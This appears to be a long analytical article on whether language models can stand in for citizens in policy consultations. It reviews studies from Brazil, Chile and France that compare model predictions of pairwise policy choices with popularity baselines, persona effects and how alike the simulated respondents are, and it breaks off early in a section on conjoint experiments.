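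The same figure gives reason to doubt the starting point of 0.30. An R² of 0.722 is a correlation of 0.85, so about 85% of the variation in the win rates from a group of 53 reflects real differences between proposals and 15% is noise. A group of 13 should have about four times as much noise, so its R² with the full group should be roughly 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.60), or about 0.6. This estimate is rough, but it's twice the value Gudiño and colleagues report.

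The researchers may have drawn an unusually unrepresentative group of 13. Neither the article nor its supplement gives the number of groups they tried. If an R² of 0.6 is more typical for a group that size, predictions that raise it to 0.75 are still useful, but the gain is 0.15 rather than 0.45. By the same calculation, answers from about 25 real people would reach 0.75 without a model. The predictions for 51 people would then have raised R² about as much as a dozen extra interviews, while real answers from those 51 people would have raised it to about 0.9.

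The test was also easier than a real consultation in some ways. The 13 people were drawn at random from the group whose opinions the researchers wanted to know, whereas people who respond to a city's online survey choose to take part. The added people's descriptions were real, so the model could partly correct for a sample with, for example, too few conservatives. The model also predicted answers to the exact pairs those people had seen. A city could get the mix of ages and sexes from a census and pick its own pairs, but it would often have to estimate the political mix.

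Gudiño and colleagues did not fit a statistical model to the same 13 people for comparison, such as a regression that estimates how left-wing and right-wing people differ on each candidate's proposals and then reweights the sample to the known political mix. They also did not report R² for the predictions alone. Without these comparisons, it's hard to say how much of the 0.75 came from what the language models already knew about politics, how much from the 13 people, and how much from having a better mix of participants. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* calls for comparisons that give methods with and without a language model the same amount of human data.

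There is some reason to think that a language model would have done better than the regression. Bang and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method (gradient-boosted trees) on real poll results and the wording of the questions, and its predictions were only as informative as answers from 9 respondents. When they added Claude Fable 5.2's predictions as an input, that number rose to 34. General knowledge of what people tend to want is valuable when there is very little local data, and a regression fitted to 430 choices doesn't include any.

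R² does not measure errors in the level of the win rates, which is a particular concern with the 5% sample because most of its choices are predictions. The totals can also hide a loss of variety among people, as Fuentes-Jofre and Candia warn about simulated publics. Disagreement is harder to measure than popularity even with real answers. In the French data, Navarrete and colleagues needed about 40,000 answers to get close to the final popularity ranking and about 300,000 to get equally close to the final divisiveness ranking. A good augmented ranking is therefore little help to a government that wants to know which proposals divide people.

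### Using the sample to correct the model

Gudiño and colleagues counted each predicted choice as if a person had made it. Survey statisticians have a more cautious alternative called prediction-powered inference, which uses the real answers to measure and remove the model's average error. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula, which in words is:

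estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people in the sample

For example, suppose a model predicts a 30% win rate for privatisation across the population. Among the people in the sample it predicts 35%, but the actual rate is 27%. The model is 8 points too high where the researchers can check it, so they lower the population estimate from 30% to 22%. If the sample is random, this removes the model's bias on average, however poor the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

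This protection makes the gain much smaller. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and an American health survey. Statistical predictors trained on survey data improved estimates of averages by as much as adding about 7–12% more respondents would, and language models improved them by less. For a group of 13, a 10% gain equals about one extra person.

Wei and Zhu show that a model's predictions can make a sample of n people roughly as informative as a sample of n / (1 − R²), where R² here measures how well the model predicts individual answers. LLaMA-2 matched 77% of choices after training on half of the volunteers, which would correspond to an R² of about 0.29 if the questions were evenly split. Even with that accuracy, a sample of 13 people would be only about as informative as one of 18.

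Relying more on the predictions can bring larger gains, but it can also cause large errors. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of simulating answers to three American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected averages were off by 35–86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the errors to about 3–5%. The effective sample size increased by at most 14%, and this gain shrank as the number of real answers grew.

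Researchers should not train and correct a model with the same people's answers, because a model's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. They therefore have to split their sample between fine-tuning and correction. With 1,000 real answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the least biased estimates when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Gudiño and colleagues used every sampled choice for fine-tuning, which left none for correction. With only 13 people, holding some back would have left the model with even less to learn from, and the correction would have been very noisy.

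## Chile, France and Brazil: untuned models against simple human baselines

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured the popularity baseline that the Brazilian study lacked, but only for Chile. Always picking the more popular proposal correctly predicted 67.9% of people's choices there, while the language models they tested correctly predicted 53–61%. The models were not fine-tuned, so their predictions relied only on general knowledge and a very short description of each person.

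### The replayed choices

The Chilean data come from Chilecracia, a website that went online shortly after mass protests broke out in October 2019. Visitors saw two policy proposals at a time and picked the one they would prioritise. The site collected about three million choices among 90 proposals. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia kept the people who had given their age and political position and had made at least 20 usable choices. They drew 2,000 of them at random and removed nine who weren't confirmed adults. That left 1,991 people, about two thirds of them men, with an average age of 36. The dataset contains the first 20 choices each person made, or 39,820 choices.

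More than nine in ten of these choices were between proposals from different policy areas, such as health and housing. This probably makes the choices hard to predict from someone's politics, because two people can support both proposals and still disagree about which is more urgent.

The French and Brazilian choices come from the 2022 election websites. The French group has 843 adults and 16,860 choices, and the Brazilian group has 434 adults and 8,680 choices, again 20 per person. The earlier experiment had fewer volunteers than the Brazilian group, 267, because Gudiño and colleagues used only people who had seen proposals two at a time.

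Navarrete and colleagues showed other visitors to these websites several proposals on one screen (four to six in France, five in Brazil), asked which ones they approved of, and then had them rank the approved ones. The researchers converted these answers into pairs. If someone approved of A and rejected B, the pair counts as a choice of A over B, even though the person may never have compared the two. The French website had no two-proposal version, so every French choice in the replay must come from a conversion like this. For Brazil, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia don't specify how many of the pairs were direct comparisons.

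### Three facts about each person

The model was prompted in the country's own language to simulate one person's decision in Chile in 2019, or in France or Brazil during the 2022 election. It was instructed to use only the profile supplied, without inventing other traits or experiences or using information about later events.

The profile gave the person's age (an age band in France and Brazil), sex and left–right self-placement on three lines. Self-placement was a bare number, such as 7/10 in Chile or 4/5 in the other two countries. The question and the two proposals followed, and the model had to answer A or B without explaining. The prompt contained none of the person's other choices and no information about how popular the proposals were.

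Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested nine open-weight models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Ministral 3. Anyone can download these models, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with exactly the same versions. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so they did not write out intermediate steps before answering. Each model answered all 39,820 Chilean questions at three temperatures (0, 0.2 and 0.7), which makes 27 conditions.

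### Barely better than a coin flip in Chile

Matched agreement across the 27 conditions ranged from 51.0% to 57.1%. The table shows the results at temperature zero, with each model's size in billions of parameters. Google labels its smallest model E4B.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 53.7% (E4B) | 57.1% (12B) | 56.7% (31B) |
| Qwen3 | 54.4% (8B) | 54.6% (14B) | 52.3% (32B) |
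| Ministral 3 | 51.0% (3B) | 53.4% (8B) | 54.6% (14B) |

With this many choices, the margin of error is about half a percentage point if the choices are independent, so most of these models were clearly better than chance. But the best model was still wrong about 43% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the largest Qwen3 was the worst of its family. Temperature made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 54.2% at zero and 54.0% at 0.7.

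The researchers then tested three models further at temperature zero. They chose Gemma 4 12B because it had the highest agreement, and Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3 14B because they led on other measures. Each model answered every question with and without the person's political self-placement, and with the two proposals in both orders. In Chile, agreement across the 12 combinations of model and prompt ranged from 52.3% to 59.8%, and the highest figure came from a prompt without the self-placement.

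### Why the French and Brazilian scores need both orders

The French and Brazilian files always list the chosen proposal first. This order probably has nothing to do with what people saw on the screen, but if a test kept it, a model that always answered A would match every choice.

Swapping the proposals would make such a model get every choice wrong, so its accuracy averaged over both orders would be 50%, the same as guessing. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia therefore use the average over both orders, and over the prompts with and without self-placement, as their main result for these two countries.

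| Country | Model | Chosen proposal first | Chosen proposal second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Gemma 4 12B | 76% | 62% | 68.7% |
| France | Qwen3 32B | 72% | 59% | 65.4% |
| France | Ministral 3 14B | 58% | 72% | 65.1% |
| Brazil | Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 51% | 61.2% |
| Brazil | Qwen3 32B | 72% | 55% | 63.6% |
| Brazil | Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 66% | 57.2% |

Gemma and Qwen leaned towards option A and Ministral towards option B. The real gap between Gemma and Ministral in predicting Brazilian choices is about four points, but using the files as they came would have put it at 22 points, with Gemma at 71% and Ministral at 49%.

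The same averages for Chile are about 58% for Gemma, 55% for Qwen and 56% for Ministral. The tests were too different to show that these models understand French people best, since the proposals, political scales, languages and volunteers all changed from one country to the next. The French pairs may also have been easier to predict. Navarrete and colleagues report that about 90% of the French pairs in their full dataset came from approvals and rejections. Predicting that someone prefers a proposal they approve of to one they reject should be easier than predicting which of two appealing proposals they prefer.

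### How often the order changed the answer

The researchers translated each A or B back into the proposal it stood for, then counted how often a model's choice changed when they swapped the order of the two proposals. The table shows the percentage of choices that changed, first with the person's self-placement in the prompt and then without it.

| Model | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
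| Gemma 4 12B | 22.1 / 16.6 | 21.2 / 12.3 | 28.4 / 17.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.1 / 31.2 | 24.1 / 18.7 | 26.3 / 23.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.4 / 22.0 | 22.1 / 25.9 | 23.9 / 30.2 |

So between 12.3% and 31.2% of the models' choices depended on which proposal came first. Random variation in the output can't explain much of this. In a side experiment with a smaller Qwen3 model at temperature zero, repeating the same request changed the answer in only 0.55% of cases.

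This is still an improvement on the untuned models that Gudiño and colleagues tried in 2024, which always answered A. Navarrete and colleagues found that people also switch. When participants ranked the same two proposals again, they reversed their order about 21% of the time in France and 11% in Brazil. But those people may have been nearly indifferent or may have reconsidered, whereas the model switched only because the layout of the question changed.

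Order dependence lowers matched agreement in a predictable way. When a model switches with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so those choices contribute 50%. This gives:

average agreement = (stable share × accuracy on stable choices) + (unstable share × 0.5)

With self-placement in the prompt, Gemma's average agreement in Chile was 57.0%, and 77.9% of its choices were stable. Its accuracy on the stable choices must therefore have been (0.570 − 0.221 × 0.5) / 0.779, or about 59%. Across all the models and prompts, the same calculation gives 54–62% in Chile, 68–73% in France and 56–70% in Brazil. Ignoring a model's unstable answers would help a little, but most of the errors in Chile have some other cause.

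### Popularity predicts better than the models

For the Chilean baselines, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used each participant's first 18 choices as training data and tried to predict the last two. They compared the language models with several much simpler methods on the resulting 3,982 test choices.

| Predictor | Human choices it learned from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | None | 50.0% |
| Always the letter that people chose more often | 35,838 | 50.9% |
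| Three untuned language models, 12 versions | None | 53.0–61.4% |
| Spatial model | 35,838 | 66.2% |
| Proposal popularity | 35,838 | 67.9% |
| Demographics plus proposals | 35,838 | 68.7% |

The popularity baseline always picks the proposal with the higher Bradley–Terry score. Each proposal appeared in about 800 training choices, so the scores should be fairly precise. The baseline was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the best version of any language model. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline's accuracy runs from 66.5% to 69.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

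Adding demographic information to the identities of the proposals increased accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. At least with this method, knowing a person's demographics hardly helped predict their choice once it was clear which proposals were popular.

The researchers developed the spatial model, DYNAMAP, and have applied for a patent on it. It places people and proposals on a two-dimensional map and learns the positions from the choices people make. It did slightly worse than popularity, even though it was the only method that used each person's own 18 earlier choices. Eighteen choices may be too few to place someone accurately on the map, or two dimensions may be too few to describe what people want. In either case, 66.2% isn't an upper limit on what a predictor could achieve, and the researchers don't present it as one.

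They didn't test how well one participant's answer predicts another's, but the popularity result gives a rough minimum. If the more popular proposal wins 67.9% of the time on average, two randomly chosen participants should agree on a pair at least 0.679² + 0.321² ≈ 56% of the time, and more often if the majority is much larger on some pairs than on others. The weaker versions of the language models therefore probably did worse than a random Chilean participant would have.

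### What this means for the Brazilian accuracies

GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon matched about 70% of the Brazilian volunteers' choices after fine-tuning on other volunteers' choices among the same proposals. If popularity alone predicts 68% of choices in Chile, much of the Brazilian score could also come from learning which proposals are popular.

This inference from one dataset to another could be wrong. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia report no popularity baseline for Brazil, where the proposals, volunteers and political situation were all different. Each proposal also appeared in only about 130 of the training choices in the Brazilian study, so its popularity was harder to learn.

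A more serious objection is that Brazilian participants were very divided. Navarrete and colleagues compared the proposals' win rates among left-wing and right-wing participants and found essentially no correlation in Brazil (R² close to 0), against an R² of about 0.30 in France. A single popularity ranking would therefore predict right-wing Brazilians' choices poorly. It would still suit most of the volunteers, who were on the left, but a model could do better by learning a separate ranking for each side. Separate rankings would make real use of the political information in the prompt, but they wouldn't capture how a person differs from others on the same side, which a personal voting agent would need to predict.

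The two sets of Brazilian results fit this explanation. On choices from the same website, the newer, untuned models scored 57–64%, while the older, fine-tuned ones scored 69–77%. The older models' most obvious advantage is that they were trained on other volunteers' choices. However, the two studies used different groups of participants and may have differed in how they treated answers that depended on the order of the options, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

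LLaMA-2's 76.7% is harder to explain by popularity because it is nine points above the Chilean baseline. Either the Brazilian choices were more predictable, the model learned something beyond popularity, or the score leaves out the answers that changed with the order. The spatial model provides some evidence that the choices were more predictable, since it scored 77.8% in Brazil and 77.3% in France, compared with 66.2% in Chile.

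But part of that difference may come from how the researchers made the pairs. Suppose someone approves of A and B and rejects C on one screen. This produces two choices, A over C and B over C. If the first is in the training data and the second is in the test data, the spatial model has already learned that the person dislikes C. Direct comparisons of two proposals, like those in the earlier Brazilian experiment, don't give the model this advantage.

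### What the models were missing

The Chilean comparison put the language models at a disadvantage in several ways. Most importantly, all the successful baselines had learned from 35,838 earlier choices that the same people made among the same 90 proposals. The language models had seen none of these choices, but their guesses were still somewhat better than chance.

The study doesn't report how many people's answers the popularity baseline needs to beat the untuned language models. If it needs 500 people, a model could save a city a lot of work, but if 20 are enough, there is little reason to use one.

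The prompt also included very little information about each person. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and self-placement, and 87% of participants shared theirs with someone else. The prompt left out education, income, occupation, religion and region. It also left out the person's earlier choices, which might have been more informative than any of these.

In a side experiment with Qwen3 8B, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added earlier choices to the prompt, but these were the model's own answers, not the person's. Agreement fell from 52.9% to 49.0%, which makes sense because a list of mostly unreliable guesses contains little information about the person and might lead the model to repeat its mistakes. The experiment did not test whether giving the model a person's real choices would help.

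Finally, the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer without reasoning. The researchers tested none of the leading closed models because they wanted fixed versions that others could rerun. The results therefore show that these nine models, used in this way, did worse than a simple count of what other people chose. A stronger model with a fuller description of the person might do better, and the small differences between model sizes in Chile aren't good evidence against this.

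### Better at ranking proposals than at predicting people

The same answers look better in aggregate. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the human choices and another to each language model's choices. They then compared each language model's ranking of the proposals with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the proposals' positions in the two lists. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

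| Country | Spearman correlation with the human ranking | Pairs of proposals in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.37–0.69 | 63–75% |
| France | 0.52–0.82 | 68–81% |
| Brazil | 0.13–0.67 | 54–74% |

Each range covers the three models at temperature zero, with self-placement in the prompt. Gemma's ranking was closest to the human one in Chile and France. Qwen's was closest in Brazil, where Ministral's ranking barely resembled the human one.

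The French and Brazilian figures in this table come from the original files, which always list the chosen proposal first. A model that always answered A would therefore match every individual choice and reproduce the human ranking perfectly. The Chilean file doesn't have this problem. For France and Brazil, the researchers also report more reliable figures, averaged over both orders and both prompts, which range from 0.56 to 0.74 in France and from 0.31 to 0.55 in Brazil.

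A correlation of 0.69 is compatible with 57% agreement because a ranking only needs to reflect what people prefer on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer proposal A to proposal B, and a model predicts A for a random 55% of people. It matches individuals only 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51% of the time, almost no better than a coin flip, but overall it favors A, as most people do. Each Chilean proposal appears in nearly 900 choices, so small leans like this add up to a clear ranking while the errors about individuals largely cancel out.

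Because people disagree, even a perfect ranking of the proposals by popularity would predict only about 68% of individual choices in Chile. Gemma's ranking, the best of the three, put about 75% of pairs in the same order as people did. If Gemma always chose the proposal it ranked higher, it would pick the more popular one in 75% of pairs and match about 59% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32). The real figure was 57.1%. This rough calculation assumes the more popular proposal wins by the same margin in every pair, but it shows that the same answers can produce a fairly good ranking and poor predictions of individual choices.

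The models were less accurate about how far apart the proposals were. Their scores for the proposals, measured on a logarithmic scale, were usually more spread out than the human scores. The ratio of the models' spread to the human spread was 1.3–2.0 in Chile, 1.0–1.3 in France and 0.9–1.2 in Brazil. A ratio of 2 means that where people split 60–40 on a pair, the model's scores typically imply a split of about 69–31. Scores can be too spread out when a model gives much the same answer for everyone, because a mild preference among real people then becomes a large majority among the simulated ones.

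So an untuned model might help a government draw up a rough shortlist, but it would be a poor guide to the size of the majorities. Even for a shortlist, a small survey could be better. In the earlier Brazilian experiment, the win rates from two separate groups of 53 volunteers had an R² of 0.72, a correlation of about 0.85. The best untuned model's ranking of the Brazilian proposals had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ranking after averaging over both orders. The two correlations are of different types and come from different participants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that asking about 50 people would have produced a better ranking than any of the three models.

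## Chile, France and Brazil: what describing the person changes

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia ran three of their language models with and without each person's left–right self-placement in the prompt, and the models predicted Chileans' choices slightly better without it. This is surprising because political position seems the most relevant of the three facts in the description. A follow-up experiment explains part of the result.

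### Removing one line from the prompt

The experiment removed the line giving the person's self-placement but kept their age and sex. Across three models and both proposal orders, including the line lowered matched agreement in all six comparisons for Chile, by 2.6–3.7 percentage points.

The table shows matched agreement averaged over both orders, first with the self-placement and then without it.

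| Model | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 57.0 / 59.6% | 68.3 / 69.2% | 58.3 / 64.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.0 / 56.4% | 63.6 / 67.3% | 62.3 / 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.7 / 57.5% | 65.3 / 65.1% | 54.3 / 60.2% |

Only Ministral in France did better with the line, by a fraction of a point. Chance is unlikely to explain the Chilean results. The 95% confidence intervals for all six drops excluded zero, though one only just, even when Fuentes-Jofre and Candia allowed for other proposals giving different results.

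But the models were clearly using the line. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to guess whether a person was on the left or right from their demographics and a summary of their policy choices. They left out the 835 Chileans who placed themselves in the centre and tested the classifier on 347 others.

| Whose choices | With self-placement in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 85.3–87.6% | 53.3–55.9% |
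| Qwen3 32B | 81.6–92.5% | 53.9–55.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 64.6–69.2% | 52.2–54.5% |

Without the line, guessing a person's politics from the simulated choices worked no better than calling everyone left-wing, which would have been right 57.3% of the time. Including the line raised the classifier's accuracy by 12.4–38.6 percentage points. With real Chileans' choices, the classifier was right only 67.4% of the time. So with the line included, Gemma and Qwen made people's politics much easier to guess from their policy choices than they really are.

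This test can't show whether the models correctly linked people's politics to their policy choices. The classifier learns from the simulated choices, so it would do just as well if simulated left-wingers consistently chose right-wing policies and vice versa, which seems close to what happened in Chile.

### Left and right the wrong way round

To compare the simulated political divisions with the real ones, the researchers calculated each proposal's political cleavage, the difference between how strongly right-identifying and left-identifying people favour it. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry models to the two groups' choices and centred each group's logarithmic scores on zero. The cleavage for proposal i is then:

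cleavage_i = (score among the right) − (score among the left)

A positive cleavage means the proposal is relatively more popular on the right. The researchers calculated the cleavage for every proposal, once from people's choices and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists. A negative correlation means the model tended to put proposals on the wrong political side.

| Country | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 32B | Ministral 3 14B |
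|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.59 | −0.44 | −0.46 |
| France | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Brazil | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

In Chile, when simulated right-wingers liked a proposal more than simulated left-wingers did, real left-wingers often liked it more than real right-wingers did. The simulated divisions were also 1.4–2.3 times as large as the real ones.

One likely cause is that the prompt gave the person's position as "7/10" without explaining which end of the scale was the left. If a model took 10 to mean far left, the number would push its predictions in the wrong direction for people on both the left and the right, and deleting it would make the predictions more accurate.

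Other research suggests that language models are sensitive to the design of numeric scales. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale, such as whether it included negative numbers, moved about 20% of the texts into a different category.

### Labelling the ends of the scale

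Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested this explanation with Qwen3 32B. They added a few words to the self-placement line to say that 1 meant extreme left and 10 (5 in France and Brazil) meant extreme right. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

| Country | Choices that changed | Gain in matched agreement | Cleavage correlation, original order | Cleavage correlation, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
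| Chile | 28.1% | 4.2 points | −0.44 → 0.41 | −0.47 → 0.39 |
| France | 20.5% | 3.1 points | 0.49 → 0.83 | 0.23 → 0.60 |
| Brazil | 22.4% | 3.7 points | 0.41 → 0.77 | 0.04 → 0.60 |

With labels, Chile's correlation went from negative to positive, which is good evidence that Qwen had often interpreted the unlabeled number backwards. The French and Brazilian correlations also rose, so the labels seem to have made the number clearer there too.

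The researchers designed this experiment after seeing the strange Chilean result. They ran it only on Qwen, so it doesn't show that Gemma and Ministral made the same mistake. Even with the labels, Qwen's divisions in Chile matched the real ones only moderately and were about 2.7 times as large. In France and Brazil, adding the labels changed Qwen from understating the divisions to overstating them.

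The gains in matched agreement are small considering how many choices changed. With only two options, every changed choice either corrects a mistake or creates one. In Chile, the labels therefore corrected about 16 of every 100 choices and made about 12 correct ones wrong.

Giving Qwen a person's politics on the labelled scale raised its agreement by one point at most, compared with leaving politics out of the prompt. Averaged over both orders, its agreement was 57.2% in Chile, 66.6% in France and 66.0% in Brazil with the labelled scale, and 56.4%, 67.3% and 65.0% without any political information. So the labels mostly undid the harm from giving the number without labels.

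In Chile, this may be because people's politics predicts little about which of two proposals they will prioritise. Adding demographics to the statistical baseline based on proposal popularity also improved it by less than a point there. That explanation works less well for Brazil, where the left and the right ranked the proposals very differently. Knowing a Brazilian participant's side should have helped noticeably, at least for the 89 right-wing participants out of 434, so Qwen probably made poor use of the information.

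### French and Brazilian gains that depended on the order

In France and Brazil, the labels raised agreement on average, but the effect depended on the order of the proposals. When the chosen proposal came first, as it does in the original files, the labels raised agreement by 12.1 points in France and 13.2 in Brazil. When it came second, they lowered agreement by 6.0 and 5.8 points. In Chile, the labels raised agreement in both orders, by 5.0 and 3.4 points.

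The reason is that the labels made Qwen choose option A more often. Averaged over the two orders, A's share of its answers rose from about 57% to 66% in France and from 58% to 68% in Brazil. That improves accuracy when A is the right answer but reduces it when B is. The share of choices that changed with the order also rose, from 24% to 38% in France and from 26% to 43% in Brazil, while in Chile it fell from 31% to 26%. It's unclear why a note about the political scale had this effect.

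A stronger lean towards A also inflates the cleavage correlation in the original order, where A is always the person's choice, and lowers it in the reversed order. The rises in the reversed order, from 0.23 to 0.60 in France and from 0.04 to 0.60 in Brazil, are more convincing because they happened despite that lean.

### Simulated people who are too alike

The study's main result concerns whether a simulated public, like a real one, includes people with different combinations of priorities. The researchers measured this with DYNAMAP, the spatial model that also served as one of the Chilean baselines. The doctoral dissertation *A Transparent Neural Architecture Reveals The Structure and Variability of Ideological Organization* (Fuentes Jofré, 2026) presents the method and applies it to people's choices in the same three countries, finding a left–right axis and a second, weaker dimension.

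DYNAMAP gives every person and every proposal a position on the same two-dimensional map. For each choice, it calculates how far the person is from each of the two proposals along each axis. A small neural network turns these distances into a probability that the person will choose the first proposal. Training adjusts the positions and the network to give higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. People who make similar choices tend to be placed close together. The program doesn't use the text of the proposals or anyone's stated politics.

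The researchers made one map from people's choices and one from each model's choices. A map's orientation and scale are arbitrary, so they rotated or flipped, moved and resized each model's map until its proposals lined up as closely as possible with the same proposals on the human map. They applied the same changes to the simulated people's positions, then measured the spread of those positions as their total variance.

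In the primary comparisons, the simulated people had only 0.4–10.5% of the human variance:

| Country | Share of the human variance |
|---|---|
| Chile, all 27 conditions | 0.4–6.2% |
| France, averaged over orders and prompts | 8.6–10.5% |
| Brazil, averaged over orders and prompts | 2.5–4.3% |

Variance is based on squared distances, so these percentages make the difference look larger than it would on the map. Simulated people with 4% of the human variance are spread about a fifth as widely as the real people, since √0.04 = 0.2.

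The exact figures also depend on DYNAMAP's random starting positions. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia repeated the analysis with 30 different starting positions for each of three models in each country. The average shares were 4–6% in Chile, 14–21% in France and 7–18% in Brazil. In all 270 comparisons, though, the simulated people were less spread out than the real ones.

The method for lining up the maps probably exaggerates the compression. It scales the model's map to minimise the squared distances between matching proposals, and when the two maps have little in common, this shrinks the model's map towards the centre of the human one. If the match explains 10% of the variance in the human proposals' positions, for example, the model's proposals end up with 10% of that variance. The same scaling shrinks the spread of the simulated people, however varied they were to begin with.

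The proposals' distances on the two maps were only weakly correlated, at 0.02–0.14 in Chile, 0.14–0.18 in Brazil and 0.24–0.31 in France, which also had the least compression. So the variance figures probably reflect both that the simulated people were too alike and that the models misplaced the policies.

The researchers warn that the short descriptions automatically limit variety, since the 1,991 Chileans had only 607 distinct profiles. It's hard to say how much of the compression this explains, because people with identical profiles usually saw different pairs of proposals, which spreads them out on the map even if the model treats them as the same person. To measure this limit, researchers would need to give people with identical profiles the same questions.

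Fuentes-Jofre and Candia declare their pending patent application for DYNAMAP as a competing interest. The matched agreement and cleavage results don't use the map, so they don't depend on whether the method is sound.

### Why more randomness doesn't help

Raising the temperature hardly made the simulated Chileans more varied. The average share of human variance was 2.8% at temperature zero and 3.1% at 0.7. A higher temperature makes each answer more random, whereas real people differ from one another in consistent ways. For example, someone who cares unusually strongly about pensions will tend to choose pension proposals repeatedly.

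In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the same problem with newer models and fuller descriptions. They used Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to simulate respondents to American political surveys, with prompts that gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5–7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in real people's. The typical spread of answers within a party was 41–91% of the human spread, and was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol. The answers were much less compressed than on the DYNAMAP maps, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

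Higher sampling temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes made the simulated opinions less uniform, but mainly by making them less stable. When a survey asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 14.9–18.1% of Qwen's answers when these methods were used.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on climate policy than others with similar politics. They also adjusted the answers to make them more consistent and match real survey totals. The correlations between opinions on different issues then matched those of the real public more closely. But they assigned the quirks at random rather than basing them on real respondents' views, so the method can make a simulated population more realistic without making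 it easier to predict what a particular person will choose.

### Personas in a city budget vote

An earlier study, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), also found that personas improved one kind of match and worsened another. In an experiment on participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, 180 students in Zurich chose from 24 city projects. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted too, with and without a persona based on each student's district, favourite type of project and priorities. When voters had to pick five projects, personas raised the overlap between GPT-4's ballots and the matching students' ballots from 0.18 to 0.30, where 1 means identical. This is a rise from roughly one and a half shared projects to a little over two, while two random ballots would share about one. GPT-4's overall ranking of the projects also moved closer to the students' (Kendall's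 tau rose from 0.39 to 0.54). But with personas, GPT-4 followed the descriptions too closely, giving more of its votes than the students did to projects in the voter's own district and favourite category. The students gave about half of their votes to other projects.

These personas may have helped more than the Chilean ones because they included what the students said they wanted from city projects. A preference for transport is more direct evidence of how someone will vote on bike lanes than a political position of 7/10. Past votes can also help. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) ranked projects in three European cities using results from earlier budget votes and no personal data. They report that their rankings match and often surpass those from the *LLM Voting* personas, although the comparison is between different cities.

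Other evidence suggests that the choice of details matters. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on American and German surveys. On average, personas brought the predicted distribution of answers closer to the real one, especially on questions that divided people. They worked best when the researchers chose the five details that correlated most strongly with the answers in real survey data, and less well when a language model chose them. Choosing details by correlation requires real answers to the same question or a similar one. The study scored whole populations, so it is consistent with the Chilean finding that a detail can make predictions for individuals worse.

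## Conjoint experiments: choosing between packages of policies

Most laws and treaties combine several decisions, such as who pays, who takes part and what happens to those who break the rules. Political scientists study these packages with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two packages with randomly varied attributes. The aim is to find out how much each attribute adds to or subtracts from a package's appeal.

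Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, asked 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between international climate agreements. A respondent might have seen a pair like this:

| Attribute | Possible levels | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to households | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5% of GDP | 1% | 0.5% |
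| Who pays | Four rules, such as "only rich countries pay" | In proportion to current emissions | Only rich countries |
| Countries taking part | 20, 80 or 160 out of 192 | 160 | 20 |
| Their share of world emissions | 40, 60 or 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Who monitors | National governments, the UN, an independent commission or Greenpeace | Independent commission | National governments |
| Sanctions for missing targets | None, low, medium or high | Low | None |

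Each person made four choices, for a total of 34,000. The levels can form 2,880 different agreements, too many for anyone to rank. But because the levels are random, agreements with 160 countries are on average no cheaper or better monitored than agreements with 20. If people choose the 160-country agreements more often, the number of countries must be the reason.

### Win rates for parts of a package

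The marginal mean of an attribute level is the share of packages containing it that people choose:

MM(a) = (times people chose a package with level a) / (times a package with level a appeared)

In a forced choice between two packages, this is a win rate for a single level. Suppose people see 450 pairs, which contain 900 agreements, 300 with each number of countries:

| Countries taking part | Times shown | Times chosen | Marginal mean | Difference from 20 countries |
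|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 126 | 42% | – |
| 80 | 300 | 153 | 51% | +9 points |
| 160 | 300 | 171 | 57% | +15 points |

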